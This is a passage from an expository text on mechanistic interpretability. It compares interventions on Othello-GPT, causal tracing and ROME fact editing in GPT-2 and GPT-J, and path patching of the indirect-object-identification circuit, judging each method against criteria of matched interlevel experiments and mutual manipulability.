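The network may also have a way to find legal moves without using the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the midpoint of a game, the right moves often emerge at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to late positions still worked, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the encoded board can drive the output there. It is less clear whether the network needs the board there, since an edited board might override a second route that would have been enough on its own. To find out, an experimenter would have to delete the board information from these positions without replacing it, as in amnesic probing.

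### Impossible boards and the matching condition

Neither team copied activations from another game, so the network may never produce the edited activations in ordinary play. For the reachable boards, at least one game leads to the position, but decoding the right board with a probe does not prove that the edited activations are close to those from that game. No game leads to the unreachable boards. Nor does any game lead to a position with a disc erased, because a board always holds four more discs than the number of moves played, and erasing one leaves only three more.

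Li and colleagues chose impossible boards as a stringent test because they are far from anything in the training data. But that distance is a defect by the standard of matched interlevel experiments, because Matching requires values that the top-down test could have produced. Whether the edits violate Matching depends on the size of the component. An impossible board is a value that the encoding of the whole board never takes, whereas "black on E6" is an ordinary value for the encoding of a single square, and only its combination with the other squares is new. The low error rates support treating the single square as the component, since the later layers evidently respond to the squares in combinations that never occur in play. Even for a single square, adding a direction with too large a multiplier could push the encoding beyond its normal range.

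Standard interventions often cause such departures from normal activations, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They distinguish harmless departures, which make no difference to behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that are normally dormant. A dormant pathway is unlikely to explain the Othello results. The probes were trained on board states, not legal moves, so only the choice of layers was tuned to produce the right output. A pathway that real games never activate would have had to produce the correct moves by accident for almost all of 2,000 boards. This argument doesn't apply to methods that find a subspace by optimising the intervention itself, because they are tuned to produce the right output.

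### Harding's three conditions

Li and colleagues claim that the board encoding represents the board, not only that it is a component. Millière and Buckner take three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: an activation pattern must carry information about a feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the network must be able to misrepresent the feature. Standard probing provides evidence only for the first condition. Millière and Buckner add that departure from the training data alone should not explain the effects of an intervention, which is similar to Matching.

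Harding's information condition corresponds to Craver's top-down test and her use condition to his bottom-up tests, though she asks for slightly more than he does. Her use condition, as quoted in *Representation in large language models* (2025), requires the system to use the same information that the pattern carries. A component that responded to one property of the input but affected the output through another would pass Craver's two tests but not Harding's. The Othello edits meet her stricter condition because the moves changed to fit the edited board.

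Mutual manipulability does not require that a component be able to misrepresent anything. A bicycle's spindle passes every test for a component, but it cannot be wrong about anything. After an edit, Othello-GPT's predictions follow a board that does not match the game it received, but the experimenter introduced that error. A better test would use the network's own mistakes. Garg reports that the network predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall, but in 98.67% after a player has had to pass, which the move list does not mark. If the probe read "mine" and "yours" the wrong way round in the failures, and the illegal moves would have been legal on that reversed board, the network would be misrepresenting the position in Harding's sense. However, *Representation in large language models* leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation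 alone explains success or failure.

It also criticizes Harding for tying representation to a task. Constitutive relevance is tied to a task too, which matters for models similar to Othello-GPT. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) took models that play legal moves almost 100% of the time, trained them further on small sets of new outputs, and checked whether they then treated positions with the same board alike. They did poorly on this test. An encoding that is relevant to predicting legal moves may therefore contribute little when the same network learns something else about the game.

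## Causal tracing of factual recall

Li and colleagues knew which property they were looking for in Othello-GPT before they began, but causal tracing doesn't require a guess about what an activation represents. Researchers take a fact that a language model can complete, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and disrupt the input. They then look for activations that bring back the answer when restored. The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that bypasses it.

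### Total, direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013, first published in 2001) considers a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Aspirin is then a mediator between the drug and recovery.

Let $x^*$ be the baseline (no drug), $x$ the change (the drug), $Z$ the mediator and $Y$ the outcome. Write $Z_x$ for the value that the mediator takes under $x$, and $Y_{x,z}$ for the outcome under $x$ when the experimenter forces the mediator to $z$. Averaging over patients, the total effect, the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect are

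$$\text{TE} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}],$$

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}],$$

$$\text{NIE} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}].$$

For the direct effect, each patient takes the drug, but only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, he goes without the drug, but takes as much aspirin as he would have taken with it. Both require knowing how the same patient would behave with and without the drug. A doctor can rarely find this out, but a researcher can find out the equivalent for a neural network by running it twice.

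The indirect effect is the effect of an activation patch, with $x^*$ as the base input and $x$ as the source. It therefore measures success in the excitatory test. The inhibitory test is there too, as the difference between the other two effects:

$$\text{TE} - \text{NDE} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}].$$

The second quantity is how much of the effect on the outcome disappears when the input changes but the mediator is held fixed. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the indirect effect this way because the direct and indirect effects then always add up to the total effect, which they don't always do under Pearl's definition.

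The two versions can give very different results, as one of Pearl's examples shows. A patient takes aspirin only if he takes the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, because it does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, Pearl's indirect effect is zero too, although the drug cures him. The second version attributes the whole effect to the aspirin. Like the attention head in the "Nobel Peace" example, the aspirin is necessary for the outcome but cannot produce it alone.

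### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. They measured bias as the probability of the unstereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" and set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man".

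They ran this on 2,873 sentences about professions. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network) and in the first layer. For attention heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They replaced the heads' attention weights with those the heads would have had if the pronoun were "he". In the small version of GPT-2, ten heads together matched the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six their search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

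This is a good design by the standard of matched interlevel experiments because it patches between two ordinary sentences. Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which surprised them because the network is nonlinear. By the equation above, the excitatory and inhibitory tests therefore gave similar results, so cases like Pearl's patient cannot have dominated. But the ten heads may not be the whole mechanism. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, so a small group that leaves them out can match the effect of the full set.

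### Three runs and a search

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to ask where a language model recalls facts. They replaced the changed word with random noise. For each fact the procedure has three steps:

1. In the clean run, the network reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter stores all its activations.
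2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here those of "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the noise again but overwrites the hidden state (the residual stream after one layer, at one token) with its value from the clean run.

The third step is repeated for every layer and token. With $P$ for the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*$ for its probability in the corrupted run, the effects are

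$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}(o) - P_*(o),$$

where $h$ is the restored state. The corrupted prompt plays the part of Pearl's baseline.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers necessarily had large effects, because the network computes its prediction from them. They also discovered a second site with large effects, at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

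A hidden state combines the outputs of all earlier layers, so the team also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring one output at a time had almost no effect. Restoring ten consecutive layers together recovered up to 6.6 points at the last subject token for MLPs and 1.6 for attention layers.

Meng et al. then restored the hidden state at a single token while freezing that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such pattern. Freezing the MLPs adds an inhibitory test that restoration alone does not provide, and the result supports the view that factual recall depends on the middle-layer MLPs processing the subject's name.

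Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. These results are averages, and individual prompts varied considerably. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, for example, the decisive states were at "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### Noise as a substitute for a second input

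Restoration gives one state a natural value, but the activations around it in the corrupted run aren't natural. A network has one fixed embedding for each token, and adding noise produces vectors that aren't the embedding of any token, so no text could cause those surrounding activations. Matching does not rule this out because it concerns only the activity of the part.

Adding noise is also a poor top-down test. The noise enters before the first layer, so it changes almost every later activation at the subject's position to some degree. Comparing runs with and without noise therefore does little to separate parts that respond to this particular subject from parts that respond to any disturbance. Replacing one landmark with another is more selective because parts that handle what the two subjects share should hardly change, as in the example of Merkel and Biden.

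Swapping names therefore tests how the network distinguishes the Space Needle from other landmarks, while adding noise tests a different phenomenon, how the network gets any usable information from the name at all. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats noise, constants and values from alternative inputs as distinct operations that will uncover different kinds of component. A component that appears only under noise may be a standing condition for distinguishing landmarks, rather than an error of the method.

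In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL and restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, where replacement gave no salient peak. Across window sizes, the peak under noise was two to five times as high as under replacement. They don't claim that the noise results are illusory, and replacement produced the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

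They suspect that noise breaks the network's normal operation, and their best evidence comes from a different task. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", some attention heads find and copy the missing name. On ordinary sentences, these heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise on the second "John", they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. An earlier group of heads guides them. Restoring that group recovered the whole logit difference when the corruption was a swapped name, but only about half of it when the corruption was noise. So noise can make a component look less important than it is, as well as exaggerate a peak.

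Meng and colleagues had tested other kinds of noise. Weaker noise reduced the total effect so much that they could hardly measure the effects of single states. Noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings produced smaller effects, but they were still large enough to trace. This shows that the pattern does not depend on one noise setting, although even matched noise does not produce the embedding of a real word.

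Their use of ten-layer windows also affects how the results can be interpreted. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, added up the effects, and compared the sums with the effects of restoring whole windows at once. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. The layers in a window may jointly perform a step that none performs alone, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In both cases, a peak from a ten-layer window is evidence about the group, not about the layer at its centre.

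Even the emphasis on the subject's last token depends partly on the measure. Zhang and Nanda divided the summed effects at that token by those at the middle tokens of the subject:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, which rank the last token above the middle tokens. Replacing probability with the logit difference reverses that order.

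Researchers have since tried to keep interventions closer to normal. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) uses averages and token replacement specifically to avoid the shift that noise causes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, scores each patched activation $a$ by its distance from the ordinary activations of the same component,

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their mean and covariance, and flags any activation with $D > 2$. This puts a number on part of the Matching condition, for which Craver and colleagues had no general measure. In causal tracing, however, the restored activation would normally pass, so an experimenter would need to score the activations around it as well.

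### Editing a fact where tracing did not find it

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by rewriting facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's average internal activation at the last token of the subject. Gradient descent finds an output $v_*$ that makes the network give a new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle. ROME then changes the weights to

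$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},$$

with $\Lambda$ chosen so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The matrix $C$, which the team estimated from Wikipedia text, keeps the disturbance to other stored keys small. Edits to a middle layer worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this held fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and found that many peaked outside layers 4–9, the range in which researchers usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and scored the result by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

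$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

If facts are easiest to change in the layers that store them, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

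ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. Scores this high left little variation for tracing to predict, so the correlation is weak evidence that tracing identifies the wrong layers. But the high scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success, including whether the new answer carried over to paraphrases. They also tried other goals, such as erasing or strengthening the true answer. Across all the combinations, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance.

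Hase and colleagues found the clearest positive relationship when they trained the network to give the true answer from a noised subject, the same kind of input that tracing uses. Even then, tracing added only about 3 points. They attribute the relationship to the shared noise, since changing the target or the direction of the edit did not produce it. This fits the suspicion that tracing partly measures how the network recovers from noise.

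### Two readings of the mismatch

One interpretation is that causal tracing fails to find the components that recall a fact. The other is that it finds them, but they are not necessarily the best places to edit. Hase and colleagues favour the second interpretation and hold that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions.

A simplified network shows how the second reading could be true. Suppose that $L$ layers each add a contribution to the logit of an answer:

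$$y = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L.$$

If layer $l$ contributes $c_l$ in the clean run and $n_l$ in the corrupted run, restoring it raises $y$ by $c_l - n_l$. Tracing then measures each layer's contribution exactly. An edit that adds $e$ to any layer raises $y$ by $e$, whether or not that layer contributed anything before the edit. Edit success would therefore be unrelated to the tracing results, even though those results are accurate.

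In the terms of matched interlevel experiments, such an edit is an excitatory test without Matching. The optimised value $v_*$ need not resemble anything the MLP produces on ordinary text, so a successful edit may be like setting unit $d$ to 0.5 in the four-unit network, which controlled the output by a route that no input used. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. But real layers are less interchangeable than the terms of a sum. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that this is a difficulty for their explanation.

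Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a stronger reason not to judge components by edits. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B and used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to these heads improved the model's answers far more than adding it to random heads, which looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each location, 16 random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training all the attention layers' output weights. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

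Success with an optimised edit is therefore little evidence that a part is a component. For the same reason, a mismatch between tracing results and edit success is little evidence against tracing. But Wang and Veitch do not show that the probes found the right heads. The candidates came from recordings, so some may have been sterile effects.

A different test of the same parts is a better check on tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports such tests for LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In both models, disabling MLPs and measuring gradients identified the same layers and tokens as causal tracing. Tracing results and edit success had a correlation across layers of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. Because the excitatory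 and inhibitory tests agreed even in Dream, its low correlation is better evidence for the second reading than anything in the GPT-J experiments.

The first reading has support too, at least for claims about single layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, a rephrasing moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few prompts, and the peak of a broad plateau can move a long way when the effects barely change. Each wording may also require slightly different processing, and so count as a different phenomenon in Craver's sense. But these results still count against the claim that one particular layer stores the Eiffel Tower's location, since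 that claim should hold when the wording changes.

Researchers who edit language models disagree about how to use causal tracing when choosing which layers to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites later work that confirmed the poor match between tracing results and editing success in further models, and chooses layers by gradients instead. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to decide where to edit, with noise of three standard deviations, as in Meng and colleagues' work, although the peak in one model, Qwen3, moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tracing effects in GPT-J peaked in layers 2–4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13–15 for instances of the rule, so it edits the two groups of layers separately.

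Tracing has had a modest advantage where researchers have compared it with a simple default. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared choosing layers by tracing with taking the last three. Tracing raised one measure of generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0 but lowered one measure of how well unrelated knowledge was preserved, from 19.8 to 17.4. Such comparisons help an editor choose a layer, but they can't show which of the two readings is right, because they all evaluate tracing by the success of an edit. To find out, a researcher could trace each fact under many wordings, using another real subject in place of the noise, and then check whether ablating the layers that tracing picks out harms recall of that fact more than ablating other layers.

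## Path patching and the indirect object identification circuit

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs recall a fact and that attention in later layers copies it to the end of the prompt. A list of important parts cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how the parts work together. Millière and Buckner hold that a mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts, their causal interactions and their organisation.

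Two small networks illustrate how much a list leaves open. Each has an input $x$ of 0 or 1, two hidden units and an output:

$$\text{Network A:} \quad a = x, \quad b = x, \quad y = a + b$$

$$\text{Network B:} \quad a = x, \quad b = a, \quad y = x + b$$

Both networks output $2x$, and in both, $a$ and $b$ equal $x$. Zeroing either unit at $x = 1$ lowers $y$ from 2 to 1, and setting either unit to 1 at $x = 0$ raises $y$ from 0 to 1. Both units therefore pass all of Craver's tests in both networks, with the same effects on $y$. But the units work in parallel in A and in series in B. To find this out, an experimenter has to change $a$ and measure $b$, which changes only in B.

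Path patching is a way to run this experiment on a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small gives Mary a higher logit than John in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

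### Patching one connection

For the source run, Wang and colleagues keep the sentence frame but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one of them as the answer. To test whether one attention head (the sender) acts directly on some later part of the network (the receiver), they proceed as follows:

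1. Run the network on both sentences and record all activations.
2. Start another run on the sentence about Mary and John. Give the sender its value from the source run, and freeze every other attention head at its value from the base run.
3. Compute what the receiver would be under these conditions, and store the result.
4. Run the sentence about Mary and John once more with nothing frozen, but overwrite the receiver with the stored value. Everything after the receiver responds normally.
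5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched run, and average over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

The freezing in step 2 blocks any influence that would reach the receiver through a third head. This is close to the definition of a direct cause that Millière and Buckner take from Woodward, in which $X$ directly causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ changes $Y$ while all other variables stay fixed. But Wang and colleagues let MLPs and normalisation steps recompute, so an influence that travels from the sender through an MLP to the receiver still counts as direct.

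The receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the network computes its logits, or the query, key or value input of an attention head. At each position, the head compares a query with the keys of earlier positions to determine how much attention each gets. It then copies a weighted mix of the values at those positions. A sender can therefore change where the receiving head attends by acting on its query, or what it copies by acting on its values.

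Later studies define a connection in different ways, so two diagrams of the same mechanism can have different arrows without contradicting each other. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also lets the MLPs recompute. Freezing them would miss every influence that runs through them. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) patches queries and values separately. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the same head at different token positions as different nodes, so a connection can belong to the circuit at one pair of positions and not at another.

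### From the answer back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards, first taking the logits as the receiver and trying each of the 144 heads as the sender. The heads they found then became the next receivers.

Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, counted from 0, then head) at the last position greatly reduced the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers because they attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

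The name movers have to copy Mary more readily than John, so something must direct their attention. Patching into their queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). These heads attend from the last position to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to that name. When Wang and colleagues patched the connections from all four heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

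The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" without attending to it, so they must get that position from heads that have already written it at the second "John". Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed two kinds of such heads. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the token after the first one, which they can find because previous token heads have marked it as following a "John". The team found the previous token heads by patching into the induction heads' keys.

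Eight backup name movers, a case of the redundancy described earlier, bring the total to 26 heads in seven classes. The circuit uses most heads at only one or two positions, so it contains just 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit detects which name occurs twice, steers attention away from that name, and copies the other name.

### What each class of heads was tested for

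The path patches are bottom-up tests whose values come from contrasting inputs. The attention patterns and the measurements of what each head writes are recordings of activity during the task.

| Class | Heads | Result of patching | Recorded activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Logit difference falls | On average 59% of attention on "Mary"; the more attention, the more the head raises that name |
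| Negative name movers | 2 | Logit difference rises | Attend to names, write against them |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Falls, through the name movers' queries | On average 51% of attention on the second "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Falls, through the S-inhibition heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Falls, through the S-inhibition heads | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
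| Previous token | 2 | Falls, through the induction heads' keys | Attend to the preceding token |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Large effects only after the name movers have been knocked out | Four resemble name movers, four behave in other ways |

So every class of heads has both bottom-up and top-down evidence, though the two are not equally strong. A top-down test compares two inputs, but most of the recordings come from IOI sentences alone. The patches make up for this, since a successful patch is also top-down evidence.

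The bottom-up evidence is mostly inhibitory. Patching in activations from a sentence with three different names removes the information about which name occurs twice without indicating a different answer, so the network loses its bias toward Mary but doesn't gain one toward John. To show that a class of heads can drive the output, an experimenter needs source sentences that favour the other name.

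Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment on the S-inhibition heads. They built sentences that differed from the original in the repeated name, in its position, or in both, and patched in the outputs of all four heads together. The logit differences between Mary and John were:

| Repeated name in the source sentence | Same position as in the original | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
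| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let $p$ be 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one, and let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The results then fit

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. When both signals point the other way, the network prefers John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary, so the S-inhibition heads pass the excitatory test as well. The formula also reveals that they rely more on where the repeated name stands than on which name it is.

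The duplicate token and induction heads appear to pass it too. Patching them from sentences with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. The smallest of those drops with an opposite position was from 3.55 to −0.99, and even 88% of it would take the logit difference below zero. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of the drop, which fits the claim that these heads supply the position signal.

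For the name movers, which have no comparable patch, Wang and colleagues instead calculated from the weights what each head would write if it gave all its attention to a single name. For all three heads, that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Although this calculation neither records from nor intervenes on a running network, it is good evidence that the name movers could drive the output towards either name.

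The evidence is weakest for three heads that the team labelled "fuzzy" members of their classes. Head 5.8, for example, counts as an induction head although it gives less than 10% of its attention to the token after the first "John". The patches support its relevance, but the recordings are weak evidence that it does what its label implies.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

After finding the heads one connection at a time, Wang and colleagues tested whether the whole set could do the task. They replaced the output of every head outside the set with its average over sentences with three different names. Ordinary IOI sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved that information. The researchers also averaged separately within each sentence template, which preserves grammatical information. The ablation therefore leaves in place the contribution of heads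 that only establish that a name must come next, which makes them standing conditions in this experiment.

Here $M$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the average logit difference after ablating everything outside a given set. Wang and colleagues propose three criteria.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform like the full network, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full network's score of 3.56, so the circuit is usually said to have achieved 87% of the network's performance.

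**Completeness** requires the circuit to contain everything the network uses. Suppose that a network has two separate chains of heads, either of which is enough for the task. One chain alone would be perfectly faithful. The remedy is to damage the circuit and the network in the same way and see whether they still agree. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

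should be small. If $K$ is the one chain in the circuit, the circuit fails while the network carries on with the other chain, and the difference is large.

**Minimality** requires every head $v$ in the circuit to matter. For each one there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

The circuit did well on minimality, although the threshold was low. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, and some of the backup heads barely exceeded that. The completeness results were mixed. The gap stayed small when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what the circuit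 was missing.

A comparison with a smaller circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. Leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the fuzzy heads gives a circuit of 13 heads with a gap of only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it would be the better explanation. But when the team removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the full network did much better than the small circuit.

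Minimality and completeness go beyond Craver's inhibitory test, which fails for kidneys because each can compensate for the loss of the other. Minimality allows a surgeon to remove one kidney before testing the second. But it also means that a head can qualify because of what it does in a damaged network, even if it does almost nothing in an intact one.

None of the three criteria tests the connections between heads shown in the circuit diagram. The ablations remove heads but leave all the connections among the remaining heads intact, so a circuit with the right 26 heads and entirely wrong connections would get the same scores. The ablations also leave every MLP in place, although knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The 87% is therefore the performance of the 26 heads together with every MLP in the network.

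### Testing which paths matter

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to test the connections in a proposed circuit. They list the paths they believe matter, patch all the others at once, and predict that the model's behavior will not change. Wang and colleagues instead patch a connection they suspect is important and look for a change.

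To patch one path without disturbing the rest, they give each path its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to a residual stream:

$$y = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input occurs four times, once for each path to the output. Labelling the copies gives

$$y = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

The experimenter can then test the hypothesis that $f_1$ does not use $f_0$'s output by changing $x_3$ to another input, leaving the other three copies alone, and checking whether $y$ stays the same.

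Real networks rarely pass such a test exactly, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how badly a hypothesis fails. Let $U$ be the average change in the output when the second input goes into the supposedly unimportant paths, and let $T$ be the average change when it goes into all of them. The proportion explained is

$$1 - \frac{U}{T}.$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the size of the change for each input before averaging. They point out that if you average first, as Wang and colleagues do, errors in opposite directions can cancel, which makes a circuit look more faithful than it is.

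They tried their method on induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. On the standard account, a previous token head supplies an induction head's keys, while its queries and values come straight from the tokens. This account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the network's prediction error. Adding paths on which first-layer heads pass on the current token raised the figure to 48.6%, and letting the heads match several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. Adding paths for one head's tendency to repeat any token that is generally likely to recur raised it to 73.5%. The IOI diagram has the same arrow from previous token heads to induction heads. Although the IOI network is different, its arrow may also simplify several routes.

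A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but not that the other paths contribute nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. With three voters, any two decide the outcome, so a hypothesis that names only two scores 100% even though the third always votes too. Patching everything outside the hypothesis is thus a collective inhibitory test, and it can miss redundant parts just as a test on a single part can.

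The choice of the second input matters for paths as much as for components. After "The organization estimates that" and a number with a hyphen, GPT-2 small usually continues with another number. Replacing the number with noise in the input to head 5.6 lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%, while replacing it with a different number left the probability almost unchanged at 88.0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that the head helps to recognise that a number is present, which would make it a standing condition for the contrast between two numbers.

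### What connections add to mutual manipulability

Mutual manipulability tests the relation between a part and the phenomenon, and Networks A and B both pass this test with the same results. Path patching distinguishes them, because patching from sender $a$ to receiver $b$ has no effect in A but changes the output by 1 in B.

The relation between a sender and a receiver is ordinary causation between two distinct things. It raises none of the difficulties about intervening on a whole without altering its parts. But path patching also measures whether the connection matters for the phenomenon, because the final reading is the output and not the receiver. The product formula for patching extends to a connection by the chain rule. For a sender $h$ and a receiver $r$,

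$$\text{effect of patching } h \to r \;\approx\; \frac{\partial y}{\partial r} \cdot \frac{\partial r}{\partial h} \cdot \Delta h,$$

where $\partial r / \partial h$ counts only the routes that the experimenter has left open. A positive result shows that the sender differs between the two inputs, that it acts on the receiver, and that the receiver acts on the output. A null result is harder to interpret than for a single part, since any of the three factors may be zero.

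Path patching also makes matching harder to satisfy. The sender's patched value comes from an ordinary sentence, but the receiver's mixes activations from two sentences. A name mover's patched query, for example, combines one head's output on the sentence about Alice, Tom and Paul with everything else the network computed on the sentence about Mary and John. Perhaps no single sentence would produce that query.

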